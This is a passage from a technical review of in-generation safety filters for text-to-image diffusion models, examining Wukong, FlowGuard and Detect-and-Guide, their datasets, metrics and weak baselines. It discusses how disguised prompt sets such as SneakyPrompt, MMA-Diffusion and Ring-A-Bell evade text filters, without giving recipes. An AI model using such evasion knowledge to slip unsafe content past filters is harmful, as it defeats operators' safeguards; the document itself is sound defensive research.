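But explaining why the groups separate early doesn't establish whether the classifier responds to the prompt or to the image that will be generated. Huang and colleagues describe testing on natural and adversarial datasets, which again compare different prompts. Distinguishing the two possibilities would require a test using one prompt with many seeds, which IGD also lacks.

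## Wukong: reading early image features

Wukong acts at step 10 of 50, later than IGD or NDM, and reads features from inside the denoiser instead of the predicted noise. Liu and colleagues trained it on labels that describe the finished pictures. They also built a dataset with ten pictures per prompt, each from a different seed, which is the material that tests of IGD and NDM lacked. (The lead author, Mingrui Liu, is not the Liu who led the work on Latent Guard.)

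### Changing the prompt after one step

Wukong's design rests partly on a comparison of two Stable Diffusion runs. Both started with an unsafe prompt describing a bloody scene in a bathroom. One run kept that prompt to the end, and the other switched at denoising step 2 to a prompt for a dog on the grass. The second run's picture still contained blood. Liu and colleagues conclude that the early steps, when the latent still looks like static, establish a picture's basic structure and layout.

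The arithmetic of denoising makes this plausible. With Stable Diffusion's noise levels and a sampler that adds no new noise, the first of 50 steps subtracts about an eighth of the predicted noise from the latent. A guidance scale of 7.5 multiplies the difference between two prompts' noise predictions by 7.5, so the choice of prompt changes the latent in the first step by about 0.9 times the original difference. Every later step builds on that change.

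But this is a single example without a control. Liu and colleagues don't describe a run that used the dog prompt from the start with the same seed, so readers can't tell which features came from the first prompt and which from the seed. Seeds can strongly affect a picture. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) reports that a classifier could identify the seed from the finished picture with over 99.9% accuracy, and that some seeds repeatedly produced grayscale pictures, large areas of sky or borders. The seed is unlikely to explain the blood on the lawn, so the first prompt probably did leave a trace. Showing how often that happens would require tests with many pairs of prompts and seeds.

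Early steps also don't fully determine the final image. Schramowski and colleagues recommend waiting 5 to 20 steps before SLD starts steering, so that the composition stays the same, which agrees with the claim about layout. But their medium setting, which waits 10 steps, still reduced the share of inappropriate pictures from I2P prompts from 39% to 19%. Later steps can evidently remove content that was already forming. This is less of a problem for a filter, which only has to predict what image a run will produce without intervention.

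### From seven words to a verdict

Wukong borrows the weights of the denoiser's last cross-attention layer but reverses the direction of the comparison. The original layer takes each position in the latent and weighs the words of the prompt. Wukong takes each of seven category words and weighs the positions in the latent. The check has five steps:

1. The denoiser completes nine steps and runs the tenth as far as its last cross-attention layer. This gives a list of features, φ, for every position.
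2. The text encoder turns the seven words into vectors, E. Five are category names (hate, violence, sexual, harassment and shocking), while "illegal" stands for illegal activity and "wound" for self-harm.
3. The borrowed weights make words and positions comparable: Q = W_K · E and K = W_Q · φ. W_K still processes words and W_Q still processes positions, as in the denoiser, but Q and K have swapped roles.
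4. For each word, Wukong blends the features of the positions that match it best: F = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V, where V = W_V · φ and W_V is a new set of weights.
5. A small network turns each of the seven blends into a probability. The system stops the generation if the highest probability exceeds 0.5.

Suppose the only forbidden word is "dog" and the latent has four positions. The match scores are 2 for the position where a dog is forming and 0 for the other three. The softmax gives the first position a weight of 0.71 and the others about 0.10 each. If the first position has a feature value of 1 and the others have 0, the blend is 0.71. A plain average would be 0.25, making a small dog in a large picture easier to miss.

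Training leaves the denoiser and the borrowed weights unchanged. It adjusts the small network using the same kind of loss as DiffGuard's, but without class weights and summed over the seven categories. The paper is inconsistent about whether W_V is trained. One passage describes these weights as trainable, while another lists only the later layers as trainable.

When Liu and colleagues replaced the borrowed attention with a plain average, the AUROC on their own dataset fell from 0.955 to 0.865. Removing the feed-forward layers that process the blends hurt more, lowering the AUROC to 0.781. Training with only "safe" and "unsafe" labels instead of the seven categories lowered it to 0.893.

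It is less clear that the category words matter. The published attention maps cover "car" and "sexual", which have a recognisable appearance, whereas "harassment" and "illegal" have no particular one. Replacing the seven words with unrelated ones would test whether their meaning contributes or whether any seven ways of weighting the positions would work as well.

Wukong's results across denoising steps are more encouraging. Its AUROC was already above 0.7 on all three main datasets at step 1 and peaked within the first ten steps. As with NDM, the step 1 result probably comes mostly from the prompt. The later rise is what we would expect from a filter that recognises the emerging picture. IGD's accuracy fell between steps 5 and 15, which was harder to explain that way.

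### The Wukong-demons dataset

To build the dataset, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model that can also read images, for at least 50 concepts in each of the seven categories. The model then wrote 20 short scene descriptions for each concept. This process produced 7,640 prompts. The researchers used Stable Diffusion XL to generate an image from each prompt with ten recorded seeds, giving 76,400 images.

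GPT-4o-mini also labelled the pictures, answering yes or no for each category. OpenAI's moderation model classified them too, and where the two disagreed, GPT-4o-mini labelled the picture again with the moderation result included as text. People checked about 10% of the pictures, mainly the disputed ones. Liu and colleagues report "high agreement" between these checks and the final labels but give no figure. The instructions also required each prompt to contain its concept word, so the dataset has few implicit prompts like those in I2P.

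The team applied the same procedure to I2P and CoPro. The last row of the table is a calculation from the other two.

| | CoPro | I2P | Wukong-demons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures labelled unsafe | 21.35% | 32.28% | 54.29% |
| Prompts with at least one unsafe picture in ten | 56.14% | 82.77% | 90.26% |
| Prompts with both safe and unsafe pictures | At least 38.7% | At least 56.1% | At least 40.0% |

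If the seed made no difference, every prompt would give either ten unsafe pictures or none, and the first two rows would match. Let u be the share of unsafe pictures, m the share of prompts with at least one, and a the share with ten out of ten. Each of the remaining m − a prompts has at least one unsafe picture in ten, so

u ≥ a + 0.1 · (m − a), which means a ≤ (u − 0.1m) / 0.9

For I2P, a is at most 26.7%, and at least 56.1% of the prompts gave mixed results.

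But labelling mistakes inflate these figures. If the labeller wrongly flagged a random 5% of harmless pictures, 40% of the prompts that never produce anything unsafe would still have at least one flagged picture among ten.

The example in Liu and colleagues' paper illustrates this risk. They ran one suggestive prompt, about a person touching another, with seeds 0 and 1. The labeller marked the first picture safe and the second sexual, but according to its descriptions both depict hands. It described the first as artistic and the second as suggesting intimate or "potentially sexual" themes. The seed changed the picture, but inconsistent judgement of two similar pictures may have contributed as much to the change in label.

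Other vision-language models have the same weakness. *SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and Krishna, 2025) used image editing to make pairs of pictures that differ only in the detail that makes one of them unsafe. Its benchmark of more than 3,020 pictures showed that such models can struggle to tell the two apart. The exact percentages therefore depend on the labeller, but the effect of the seed is still real. Friedrich and colleagues also found it on their own model, and a dog that appears in one park scene and not in another is a clear difference.

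### What prompt-based labels measure

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* reports that 32.0% of the pictures in its own test of I2P were risky, which independently supports the 32.28% figure. About two-thirds of the pictures from the field's standard set of "unsafe" prompts are therefore safe, at least by these labels.

Imagine a test with equal numbers of I2P prompts and MSCOCO captions, one picture for each, and no unsafe pictures from the captions. Two ideal filters would score as follows:

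| | Accuracy with prompt-based labels | Accuracy with image-based labels |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that recognises every unsafe picture | 66.1% | 100% |
| Filter that recognises every I2P prompt | 100% | 66.1% |

A filter that scores well above 66% under prompt-based labels is detecting something other than unsafe images. This already seemed true of IGD, which was 91% accurate. More than half of the I2P prompts it refused would probably have produced safe images.

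AEIOU's AUROC was 0.999 in its own study, which used prompt-based labels, but 0.681 when Liu and colleagues tested it on I2P with image-based labels. The prompts and settings also differed, so the labels may not explain the whole drop, but a filter that blocks nearly every I2P prompt can't do well when most of the images are safe.

Prompt-based labels are still useful for one purpose, stopping people from retrying a prompt. Suppose a prompt produces a dog with half of all seeds, and an in-generation filter catches 90% of the dogs. Each attempt then has a 5% chance of getting a dog past the filter. If the filter's mistakes are independent, ten attempts have about a 40% chance of getting at least one through, whereas a filter that refuses the prompt blocks them all. An operator using a filter like Wukong would also have to count repeated refusals.

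A graded label avoids the choice between "safe" and "unsafe". *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* scores each prompt by the share of its ten pictures that a classifier flagged. Schramowski and colleagues did something similar when they released I2P, publishing an estimated percentage of inappropriate pictures for every prompt and separately marking the prompts that mostly produce them. Liu and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that I2P's labels are based only on the text, and later evaluators could have used these estimates instead of counting every I2P prompt as unsafe.

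### Results against text filters

Liu and colleagues compared Wukong with seven filters that work from the prompt or its embedding. GPT-4o-mini and InternVL2, another small model that accepts text and images, judged the prompt alone. All figures are reported AUROCs, and the last three columns show results for disguised prompts.

| | Wukong-demons | I2P | CoPro | MMA-Diffusion | SneakyPrompt | Ring-A-Bell |
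|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word blacklist | 0.6552 | 0.6270 | 0.6838 | 0.2502 | 0.1845 | 0.3269 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.7829 | 0.8183 | 0.8379 | 0.6513 | 0.5787 | 0.5928 |
| Text classifier | 0.7635 | 0.7752 | 0.8074 | 0.5962 | 0.4879 | 0.4277 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.7416 | 0.7127 | 0.8233 | 0.5326 | 0.5115 | 0.4798 |
| InternVL2 | 0.7289 | 0.6452 | 0.7991 | 0.5528 | 0.4920 | 0.5231 |
| Latent Guard | 0.6933 | 0.6159 | 0.7442 | 0.3721 | 0.3525 | 0.3822 |
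| AEIOU | 0.7415 | 0.6811 | 0.7216 | 0.4245 | 0.4019 | 0.4083 |
| Wukong | 0.9547 | 0.8765 | 0.9357 | 0.8338 | 0.8794 | 0.9175 |

Wukong came first on all three datasets, beating the best text filter by 0.17 on Wukong-demons, 0.10 on CoPro and only 0.06 on I2P. Wukong's training prompts came from Wukong-demons, and a language model wrote CoPro's prompts in a similar way. Only I2P has prompts from real users, so it is probably the best guide to performance in a real service.

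The choice of threshold may again distort the comparison. Latent Guard's AUROC equals its reported recall to four decimal places on all three main datasets. This would happen if Liu and colleagues calculated AUROC from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores, and averaged recall over the safe and unsafe classes. Latent Guard's figures would then depend on a single threshold, and a better-chosen one might raise them.

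The study also doesn't compare Wukong with a prompt filter trained on the same image-based labels. The two moderation models had no extra training, and Latent Guard and AEIOU used the settings from their own papers. A classifier that used the text embedding and was trained on Wukong-demons to predict which prompts usually lead to unsafe pictures would be a much stronger baseline. The seed would limit its accuracy, but perhaps not by much. The mixed results on I2P imply that even an ideal prompt filter would misjudge at least 5.6% of the pictures. The true minimum could be much higher, but Wukong misjudged 14.2% in its I2P test.

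Differences between image models explain little of Wukong's lead. Liu and colleagues argue that text filters do worse because they have no information about the model that will generate the image. But when the team repeated the main tests with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 1.5, no text filter's AUROC changed by as much as 0.02. Wukong's results were equally steady, at 0.9538 and 0.9543 on Wukong-demons.

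MSCOCO captions also complicate the results. The team added one caption to the training data for every unsafe-dataset prompt, and also used captions in testing, but didn't state the proportion. If half of the I2P test consisted of captions, a filter that could tell captions from I2P prompts, but not safe I2P prompts from unsafe ones, would have an AUROC of about 0.80. AEIOU separates captions from I2P prompts almost perfectly in its own tests but scored only 0.68 here, so this test probably contained fewer captions, unless AEIOU was working badly.

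The images in Wukong-demons would allow a test of Wukong on one prompt with many seeds, which is also missing for IGD and NDM. Liu and colleagues instead drew a random seed for each test case and report only results across prompts. Wukong's scores are more informative than IGD's because the labels are based on the images, but some of its success could still come from recognising risky prompts.

### Disguised prompts and scores below 0.5

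Latent Guard's AUROC of 0.3525 on SneakyPrompt is worse than guessing. It means that a random unsafe case scored above a random safe one only about 35% of the time, so reversing the ranking would raise the AUROC to about 0.65. A filter that simply failed to recognise disguised prompts would normally score about 0.5.

The blacklist's figures are even stranger. Liu and colleagues explain that disguised prompts contain no forbidden words, so the blacklist is right only when the model happens to draw a safe picture. But that describes accuracy. A blacklist that passes everything would have an AUROC of 0.5, not the reported 0.18.

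These three columns may actually report accuracy. If the blacklist passed nearly every prompt, its figures would mean that about 25%, 18% and 33% of the pictures were safe. Latent Guard's 0.3525 would mean it misjudged about 65% of the cases, mostly by letting unsafe pictures through. A filter that refused every request would then be right 75%, 82% and 67% of the time, and Wukong would beat it by 8, 6 and 24 points. This reading fits the explanation better, but only the underlying scores could confirm it.

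Liu and colleagues describe Wukong's loss on disguised prompts as "minimal performance degradation". If the figures are AUROCs, this is fair for Ring-A-Bell, where Wukong scores 0.04 lower than on Wukong-demons, but too generous for MMA-Diffusion, where it scores 0.12 lower and the share of wrongly ranked pairs rises from 4.5% to 16.6%. OpenAI's moderation service lost about as much on MMA-Diffusion (0.13), but on SneakyPrompt it lost 0.20 while Wukong lost 0.08.

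Wukong-demons isn't an ideal baseline for this comparison because Wukong was trained on the same kind of prompts. Wukong scores slightly higher on SneakyPrompt and Ring-A-Bell than on I2P. Testing the same prompts before and after disguising them, as Yang and colleagues did for IGD, would isolate the effect of the disguise.

The text filters also faced a harder task here than in the IGD study, where OpenAI's service had an AUROC of 99.97% on Ring-A-Bell. The safe cases in that study were ordinary captions, while those in the Wukong test seem to be disguised prompts that happened to produce safe pictures. A text filter has little chance of separating these from disguised prompts that produced unsafe pictures, but Wukong can use the picture's features.

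Wukong's large lead supports the idea that early image features hold up better than text when somebody changes the wording. But the SneakyPrompt and Ring-A-Bell sets have only 200 prompts each, and the study didn't test prompts designed to evade Wukong.

### Time saved and time added

Wukong takes 1.90 seconds to check whether an image will be unsafe. That time includes preparing the run, nine full denoising steps, most of the tenth, and running the classifier. A full run without a filter takes about four times as long.

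Compared with having no filter, Wukong saves about 6 seconds on each refused request and adds about 0.12 seconds to each accepted one. If the filter refuses a share r of requests, it saves time overall only if

6.0 · r > 0.12 · (1 − r)

which requires r to be above about 2%. With 10,000 requests, of which it refuses 100, it saves 600 seconds and adds 1,188. The total still rises by less than 1%, which is a low price for a filter, but Wukong wouldn't reduce the operator's computing bill.

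An image filter also adds time to every accepted request. If its classifier took 0.12 seconds, it would add as much time to those requests as Wukong does, and Wukong would be faster only on refused ones. Wukong therefore saves the most time for a service that receives many unsafe requests or would otherwise use a slow image classifier.

### The missing comparison with image filters

Liu and colleagues claim that Wukong is about as accurate as image filters, but they didn't test any. They explain in an appendix that image filters are typically very accurate and that their study emphasises efficiency instead.

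GPT-4o-mini labelled the test images by examining the finished pictures, as an image filter would, so its labels allow an indirect comparison between Wukong and such a filter. Wukong agreed with these labels 94.5% of the time on Wukong-demons, 92.3% on CoPro and 85.8% on I2P. If GPT-4o-mini's labels were all correct, Wukong would be much less accurate than GPT-4o-mini on I2P. A fair comparison would require people to label the pictures independently.

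Image filters also vary too much to serve as a single standard. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* tested two on Stable Diffusion 1.4, generating two images per prompt and counting a prompt as successful if at least one risky image got through. The average success rate over 14 categories was 79.0% without a filter, 66.2% with one image filter, and 51.0% with the other. A text classifier reduced it to 17.0% and a word blacklist to 11.9%.

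That test favoured the blacklist, which was written for the benchmark. It also contained no harmless prompts, so it doesn't show how many each filter would wrongly refuse. The image filters weren't designed for some of the categories, such as company logos. On explicit sexual content, the first image filter cut the success rate from 97.6% to 17.2%. An image filter can therefore work well on the content it was built for and hardly at all on the rest, and Wukong's accuracy could be similar to one image filter's and far from another's.

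In *FlowGuard*, a later study of in-generation filters, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind IGD, compared their own filter with image classifiers and vision-language models but not with Wukong. They explain that Wukong's data was unavailable and that its design doesn't carry over from one image model to another.

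## FlowGuard: one detector for several image models

An in-generation filter is trained on one image model's internal values, and another model's values mean something different. Liu and colleagues built Wukong on features from Stable Diffusion's U-Net, which have no direct counterpart in a diffusion transformer. IGD's classifier takes 16,384 inputs, which matches the size of Stable Diffusion 1.5's latent, but Stable Diffusion XL's latent has 65,536 values for a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image. An operator that offers five image models may therefore need five filters.

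Matching sizes wouldn't solve the problem. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL both store four numbers, called channels, in each cell of the latent, but the channels hold different information. *Explaining the SDXL latent space* describes XL's channels as brightness, two colour contrasts and pattern. In version 1.5, according to *Noise Crystallization and Liquid Noise* (2024), all four channels contribute to colour and none is specifically for detail. A classifier that had learned to find outlines in XL's fourth channel couldn't rely on the same channel in version 1.5.

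FlowGuard, which Yang, Fan and colleagues proposed in April 2026, converts each model's latent into a small, rough picture. The same classifier then examines the pictures from every model.

### A very small decoder

A filter could run the image model's own decoder midway through denoising and examine the result. But standard decoders are large, often 180 MB or more according to *Toward Lightweight and Fast Decoders for Diffusion Models* (2025). FlowGuard uses a linear map instead. In its simplest form, such a map computes each pixel from the matching cell of the latent:

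x̂ = W · z + b

Here z is the list of the cell's channel values, x̂ is the pixel's red, green and blue values, and W and b are the same for every cell. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, a workable formula for red is

red = 0.298 · z₁ + 0.187 · z₂ − 0.158 · z₃ − 0.184 · z₄

on a scale from −1 to 1. A cell with the values (1, 1, −1, 0) gets 0.643, which is a fairly strong red.

The idea predates FlowGuard, and *Noise-Free Score Distillation* (2023) traces it to 2022 work by Turner and by Metzer and colleagues. It works because converting colours is the easy part of decoding. *Noise Crystallization and Liquid Noise* approximated the colour conversion in Stable Diffusion 1.5 with two matrices, and concluded that the decoder mostly enlarges the picture. A filter doesn't need the larger picture. FlowGuard's rough pictures are 128 by 128 pixels, compared with 1,024 by 1,024 in the decoder's output. They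 are blurred and their colours are slightly wrong, but their main content is still recognisable.

*On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) also uses linear approximations for the autoencoders of three Stable Diffusion versions and two FLUX models, so the method isn't limited to one model family.

To add a new model, the operator collects latents and the pictures the model's full decoder makes from them, then adjusts the linear map until its output matches those pictures. This needs no safety labels or unsafe pictures. Yang, Fan and colleagues found that 100 pairs could give surprisingly clear results. That is plausible, because a cell-by-cell map has only 15 adjustable numbers for four channels and 51 for 16 channels, while 100 rough pictures contain about 1.6 million pixels. But the team sampled 2,000 pairs per model for the experiments, so the benchmark results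 don't show how well a filter with a 100-pair decoder would work.

### From a noisy picture to a verdict

At step 20 of 50 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the picture has a weight of about 0.4 in the latent and the noise has a weight of about 0.9. The linear map converts both into colour, so the noise appears as specks over the rough picture. FlowGuard removes many of these specks with a low-pass filter, which keeps broad patterns and discards fine ones.

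This helps because the noise varies independently from cell to cell, while a sofa covers many neighbouring cells. Simply averaging 25 cells has a similar effect, cutting the noise from 0.9 to 0.18 while barely changing the sofa's colour. But small objects may disappear. A dog 64 pixels wide in the full picture is only 8 pixels wide in the rough one, even before the blurring.

The classifier is a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and compares them with each other. It had already learned to recognise objects in ordinary photographs. The complete check at step t is

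x̂_t = D_lin(z_t), x̃_t = LPF(x̂_t), p_t = g(x̃_t)

where D_lin is the linear map, LPF the low-pass filter and g the classifier, which returns a score between 0 and 1. Only D_lin differs between image models. If the operator checks a set of steps S, the system refuses the request when

max over t in S of p_t ≥ δ

with the threshold δ normally at 0.5. If three checks give 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4, the system stops at the second. Each additional check is another chance to catch an unsafe picture, but also another chance of a false alarm.

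Yang, Fan and colleagues trained the classifier on about 23,000 generations from five models. A vision-language model labelled the finished pictures, and people labelled the separate test pictures. Training began with steps 30 to 49, where the content is clear, and moved in four stages to steps 20 to 30. Researchers call this order, from easy to hard, a curriculum. The training minimised

Loss = L_cls + 0.01 · L_consis

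The first term measures classification errors, and the second penalises the classifier for changing its verdict between steps of the same generation.

The team acknowledges that the two sets of labels may follow slightly different standards. The vision-language model was instructed to label a picture unsafe if there was any reasonable doubt, and people may judge borderline pictures differently.

### Results on nine generators

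The main test used rough pictures from step 20. The classifier's training data included nothing from four of the nine generators. The last column is calculated from the reported accuracy, precision and recall.

| Generator | In the classifier's training? | F1 | Unsafe pictures caught | Safe pictures refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Yes | 0.900 | 88.4% | 8% |
| FLUX.1 | Yes | 0.897 | 91.7% | 10% |
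| PixArt | Yes | 0.890 | 93.5% | 21% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Yes | 0.880 | 89.0% | 18% |
| FLUX.2 | Yes | 0.859 | 89.7% | 16% |
| Qwen-Image | No | 0.879 | 87.1% | 28% |
| Z-Image | No | 0.873 | 84.8% | 8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | No | 0.739 | 65.0% | 8% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | No | 0.735 | 66.0% | 16% |

For FLUX.1 and Z-Image, the calculation implies a different mix of safe and unsafe pictures than the dataset's counts do. By those counts, the filter would have refused 16% of the safe pictures from FLUX.1 and 12% of those from Z-Image.

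FlowGuard's classifier transfers to models it has never seen, but not reliably. It missed about a third of the unsafe pictures from Stable Diffusion XL and 3.5. Detection rates can also differ between models with similar names. FlowGuard caught 88% of the unsafe pictures from Stable Diffusion 3, the predecessor of 3.5.

The F1 for Qwen-Image looks better than it should because 71% of its test pictures were unsafe. If u is the share of unsafe pictures, a filter that refuses everything has an F1 of

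2u / (1 + u)

For Qwen-Image, that is 0.83, only 0.05 below FlowGuard's score. FlowGuard also refused more than a quarter of that model's safe pictures.

Part of the difference between generators may come from the fixed threshold. On Stable Diffusion XL and 3.5, more than 80% of FlowGuard's refusals were correct, so a lower threshold might have caught more unsafe pictures without refusing too many safe ones. Yang, Fan and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would help to distinguish a badly placed threshold from a detector that ranks safe and unsafe pictures poorly.

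An operator could reset the threshold for a new model without any unsafe pictures. Li and colleagues do this for CSTI by running the filter on 200 harmless prompts and comparing each new score s with theirs:

p_safe = (1 + number of harmless scores at or above s) / 201

The system refuses the request if p_safe is at most 0.075, meaning that no more than 14 of the 200 harmless prompts scored at least as high as the request. This limits false alarms but can't guarantee that the filter catches enough unsafe pictures.

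It is also unclear how new the held-out material was. Yang, Fan and colleagues kept the test samples out of training, but they may not have kept out the prompts. If the classifier was trained on FLUX.1's picture for a prompt, Z-Image's picture for the same prompt might be easier to classify than an entirely new scene.

### A weak set of rivals

The three models compared with FlowGuard were an image classifier from Falconsai, the safety model LlavaGuard, and the general vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. All three were tested on noisy images from step 20, but only FlowGuard had been trained on such images.

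Most of the competing detectors made crude errors. The Falconsai classifier flagged every picture from all nine generators as unsafe. Qwen3-VL did the same for FLUX.2 but apparently caught only 2% of the unsafe pictures from Stable Diffusion 3, where its precision and recall figures seem to be swapped. These results show that ordinary image checkers can't reliably classify half-finished pictures, but they don't show that FlowGuard is better than another classifier trained on the same noisy data.

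The team claims that FlowGuard leads by more than 30% in F1, which roughly matches the gap between its average of 0.85 and the three rivals' average of 0.53. The Falconsai classifier, which in effect refuses everything, averaged 0.68. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, Falconsai scored 0.731 and FlowGuard scored 0.739.

The figures for the competing filters are also inconsistent. A filter that refuses every picture has an accuracy equal to the share of unsafe pictures. The Falconsai classifier was 50% accurate on Qwen-Image, but 71% of the listed test pictures were unsafe. On FLUX.2, Qwen3-VL's results imply that 55% of the pictures were unsafe, while LlavaGuard's imply that at least 55% were safe. Either the filters received different pictures or the table contains mistakes.

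FlowGuard doesn't compare its detector with any other in-generation filter. Such a comparison is possible, because Li and colleagues later adapted two of these filters, IGD and Wukong, to five generators, including four of FlowGuard's nine. However, they didn't run FlowGuard.

### Which parts of the design matter

Yang, Fan and colleagues tested FlowGuard without its low-pass filter and with the filter set to two strengths of blurring. Stronger blurring removes more noise but also more of the picture. Both strengths improved the results, and the milder one worked better, reaching an accuracy and F1 of about 0.94 near the end of denoising.

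The curriculum had a larger effect. With it, F1 rose from 0.75 at the earliest steps tested to 0.95 at the last. A version trained at fixed noise levels peaked at 0.78 around steps 20 to 25 and fell to 0.67 by step 49, when the picture is almost finished. On a balanced test, a detector that flagged every image would also score 0.67. The fixed-noise version had probably learned to depend on a certain amount of noise.

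This shows that the classifier needs examples with different amounts of noise, but not that their order matters. Training it on the same steps in random order would test that.

FlowGuard's steady improvement as the noise clears suggests, like Wukong's early rise, that it recognises the emerging picture.

Another useful comparison would replace the noisy latent with an estimate of the finished one, as *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* does. In *InGuard*'s example from a nine-step model, the decoded estimate shows a recognisable scene by the third step, while the latent still looks noisy. FlowGuard's linear map could convert the estimate instead, which might allow a reliable verdict before step 20.

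### Savings in time and memory

Yang, Fan and colleagues report that the linear map cut the time for converting Stable Diffusion 1.5 latents into pictures from 8.1 seconds to 0.2. With 50 latents at once, the standard decoder needed more than 28,000 MiB of graphics memory, and the linear map needed less than 500. For a single latent, the standard decoder needed about 3,100 MiB, so the memory reduction in that case may be smaller than the 97% or more that the team reports.

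Decoding one picture normally takes less than 8.1 seconds, since Li and colleagues generated a complete picture with the same model, including decoding, in 2.4 seconds on an RTX 4090 graphics card. The FlowGuard measurement used 20 instances, and the 8.1 seconds may cover all of them, or several steps of each. A service that checks one step per request would therefore save much less than eight seconds. The comparison omits smaller trained decoders like those in *Toward Lightweight and Fast Decoders for Diffusion Models*, which might give clearer pictures with a moderate amount of computation.

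Stopping at step 20 skips the remaining 30 denoising steps for each refused request. CSTI stops at step 15, which reduced the total time for refused requests by 61% to 72% in tests by Li and colleagues. IGD and Wukong stop even earlier.

### Sharing a classifier or fitting a new one

A shared classifier is most useful if fitting a new one takes a lot of computing time, which depends on the design. InGuard's midway detector is an image classifier with a new first layer for each generator's latent. At the chosen steps, its average F1 was 0.26 to 1.71 percentage points lower than that of a similar classifier examining finished images. The largest version of its training set had 50,000 examples per generator, and each took 5 to 28 seconds to generate, or roughly 70 to 390 hours for all 50,000.

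The Alibaba team reduced this burden by first training the detector on latents of ordinary photographs, which the image model's encoder produced in only 0.1 to 0.4 seconds each. On Z-Image-Turbo, a detector trained this way and then on 5,000 labelled generations had an F1 of 90.2%, almost the same as one trained on 20,000 labelled generations alone.

CSTI needs far less data. For each generator and type of content, Li and colleagues fitted it on 400 prompts and used 200 more to set the threshold. Even on Z-Image, where the first 15 steps took 23.5 seconds, processing all 600 prompts would take about four hours. CSTI caught 92.4% to 95.8% of unsafe prompts on average, depending on the generator. These figures aren't comparable with FlowGuard's because the labels are prompt-based, but they show that a separate filter for each model can be practical.

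Adapting an older detector to another image model is less reliable. Wukong caught 86.9% of unsafe prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but only 76.2% on Z-Image, even after Li and colleagues adapted it.

FlowGuard still has the advantage of needing no unsafe examples for a new model. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) pursues the same goal for steering pictures away from unsafe content. It uses only safe prompts to learn how one model's internal representations correspond to another's, then transfers a "safety direction" between them. Both methods assume that the difference between safe and unsafe content looks similar across models. FlowGuard's results on Stable Diffusion XL and 3.5 show that this assumption can fail for a third of unsafe pictures.

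### What FlowGuard shows about disguised prompts

FlowGuard's classifier receives neither the prompt nor its embedding, so a plain prompt and a disguised one get the same score if they lead to the same latent. Because the wording can affect the score only by changing the image, there is more reason to expect robustness from FlowGuard than from a filter that acts at the first step, such as NDM.

Yang, Fan and colleagues didn't measure robustness to disguised prompts. Their benchmark uses about 4,000 prompts from the "toxicity" category of their dataset. They report results by generator and denoising step, not by type of prompt, so there are no separate results for disguised prompts. The appendices divide the images by generator and safety label and print a few sample prompts, but the unsafe ones describe their subjects openly. The paper also doesn't include an adaptive test.

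Disguised prompts could still evade detection by producing unusual pictures. If a reworded request for a dog produced a small or abstract dog, the low-pass filter might remove the details that the classifier needed. A detector's results on one generator also may not predict its results on another. In tests by Li and colleagues, CSTI caught 78.4% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 92.9% on Z-Image, even though they had fitted CSTI separately to each model.

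A direct test would compare how well FlowGuard detects unsafe images from disguised prompts and similar images from unaltered ones, on both familiar and new generators. The test would need labels based on the images, because disguises tuned to older models often fail on newer ones, as happened in the *InGuard* tests.

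## Detect-and-Guide and Disciplined Diffusion: correcting the image instead of refusing it

IGD, Wukong and FlowGuard all stop generating the image when they detect unsafe content. But the denoiser still has steps left at that point, so the system could instead push the latent away from the unsafe content and finish the image, as NDM's redirecting version does.

Correcting an image is most useful when only part of it breaks the rules. Suppose a service forbids dogs, and the model adds one to "A birthday party in the garden". Refusing would discard the whole image. A correction could remove the dog and keep the rest, but the system would have to find the dog in a latent that is still mostly noise.

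### Detect-and-Guide: locating the unsafe region

*Detect-and-Guide* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses cross-attention to find the region to correct. (The lead author, Feifei Li, is not the Li who led the work on CSTI.) As in Wukong, the detector scores every position in the latent against a fixed concept, using the denoiser's attention weights. The user's wording can affect these scores only by changing the denoiser's features.

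Ordinary words make poor detectors of unsafe content. The map for "nude person" spread into the background and also highlighted a cat, probably because cats don't wear clothes. So Li and colleagues tuned the concept's embedding on eight generated pictures, five unsafe and three safe. A segmentation program marked the unsafe pixels, and the safe pictures had no marks. Training left the image model unchanged and adjusted only the embedding, to raise the scores inside the marked areas and lower them everywhere else across all the denoising steps.

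Li and colleagues found that the map from a single step could be clear enough for detection. They illustrated this with examples but didn't measure how well the maps match the true regions. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026), which also corrects only the detected regions, leaves that measurement to future work too.

### Matching the correction to the region

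Detect-and-Guide adds a term to the guidance formula:

ε̃ = ε_∅ + s · [ε_c − ε_∅ − S · M · (ε_u − ε_∅)]

The three predictions use the empty prompt (ε_∅), the user's prompt (ε_c) and a description of the forbidden content (ε_u). M is 1 where the system corrects the latent and 0 elsewhere, and S is the strength of the correction. If the predictions at one position are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, a guidance scale of 7.5 gives 0.95 without correction. A correction with strength 1 moves the result to −0.55, away from the forbidden content.

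The mask M includes only positions with a concept score of at least 0.01. The strength depends on the size of the detected object and the detector's confidence:

S = 5 · (share of the picture that the object covers) · T

An object is a connected region with scores of at least 0.5, and T rises from 1 to 5 with confidence. A confidently detected dog that covers a tenth of the picture gets a strength of 2.5, while one that covers a hundredth gets 0.25. A few stray high scores therefore barely change the image, but a small dog also gets only a weak correction.

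The system makes no correction if the mask would cover at least 80% of the picture, because such a broad mask usually means that no objects have formed yet. A dog that fills the frame might therefore go uncorrected.

Both parts of the strength formula matter. Without the confidence factor, the method removed only 54% of the exposed body parts in pictures from I2P's sexual prompts, compared with 92% for the full version. Without the size factor, it removed 97% but changed harmless pictures much more.

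The method is also limited because it starts correcting only at step 5. Li and colleagues found that some prompts seem to trigger unsafe images memorised from the training data. These images form within the first few steps, and later guidance has little effect on them.

### Results on disguised and harmless prompts

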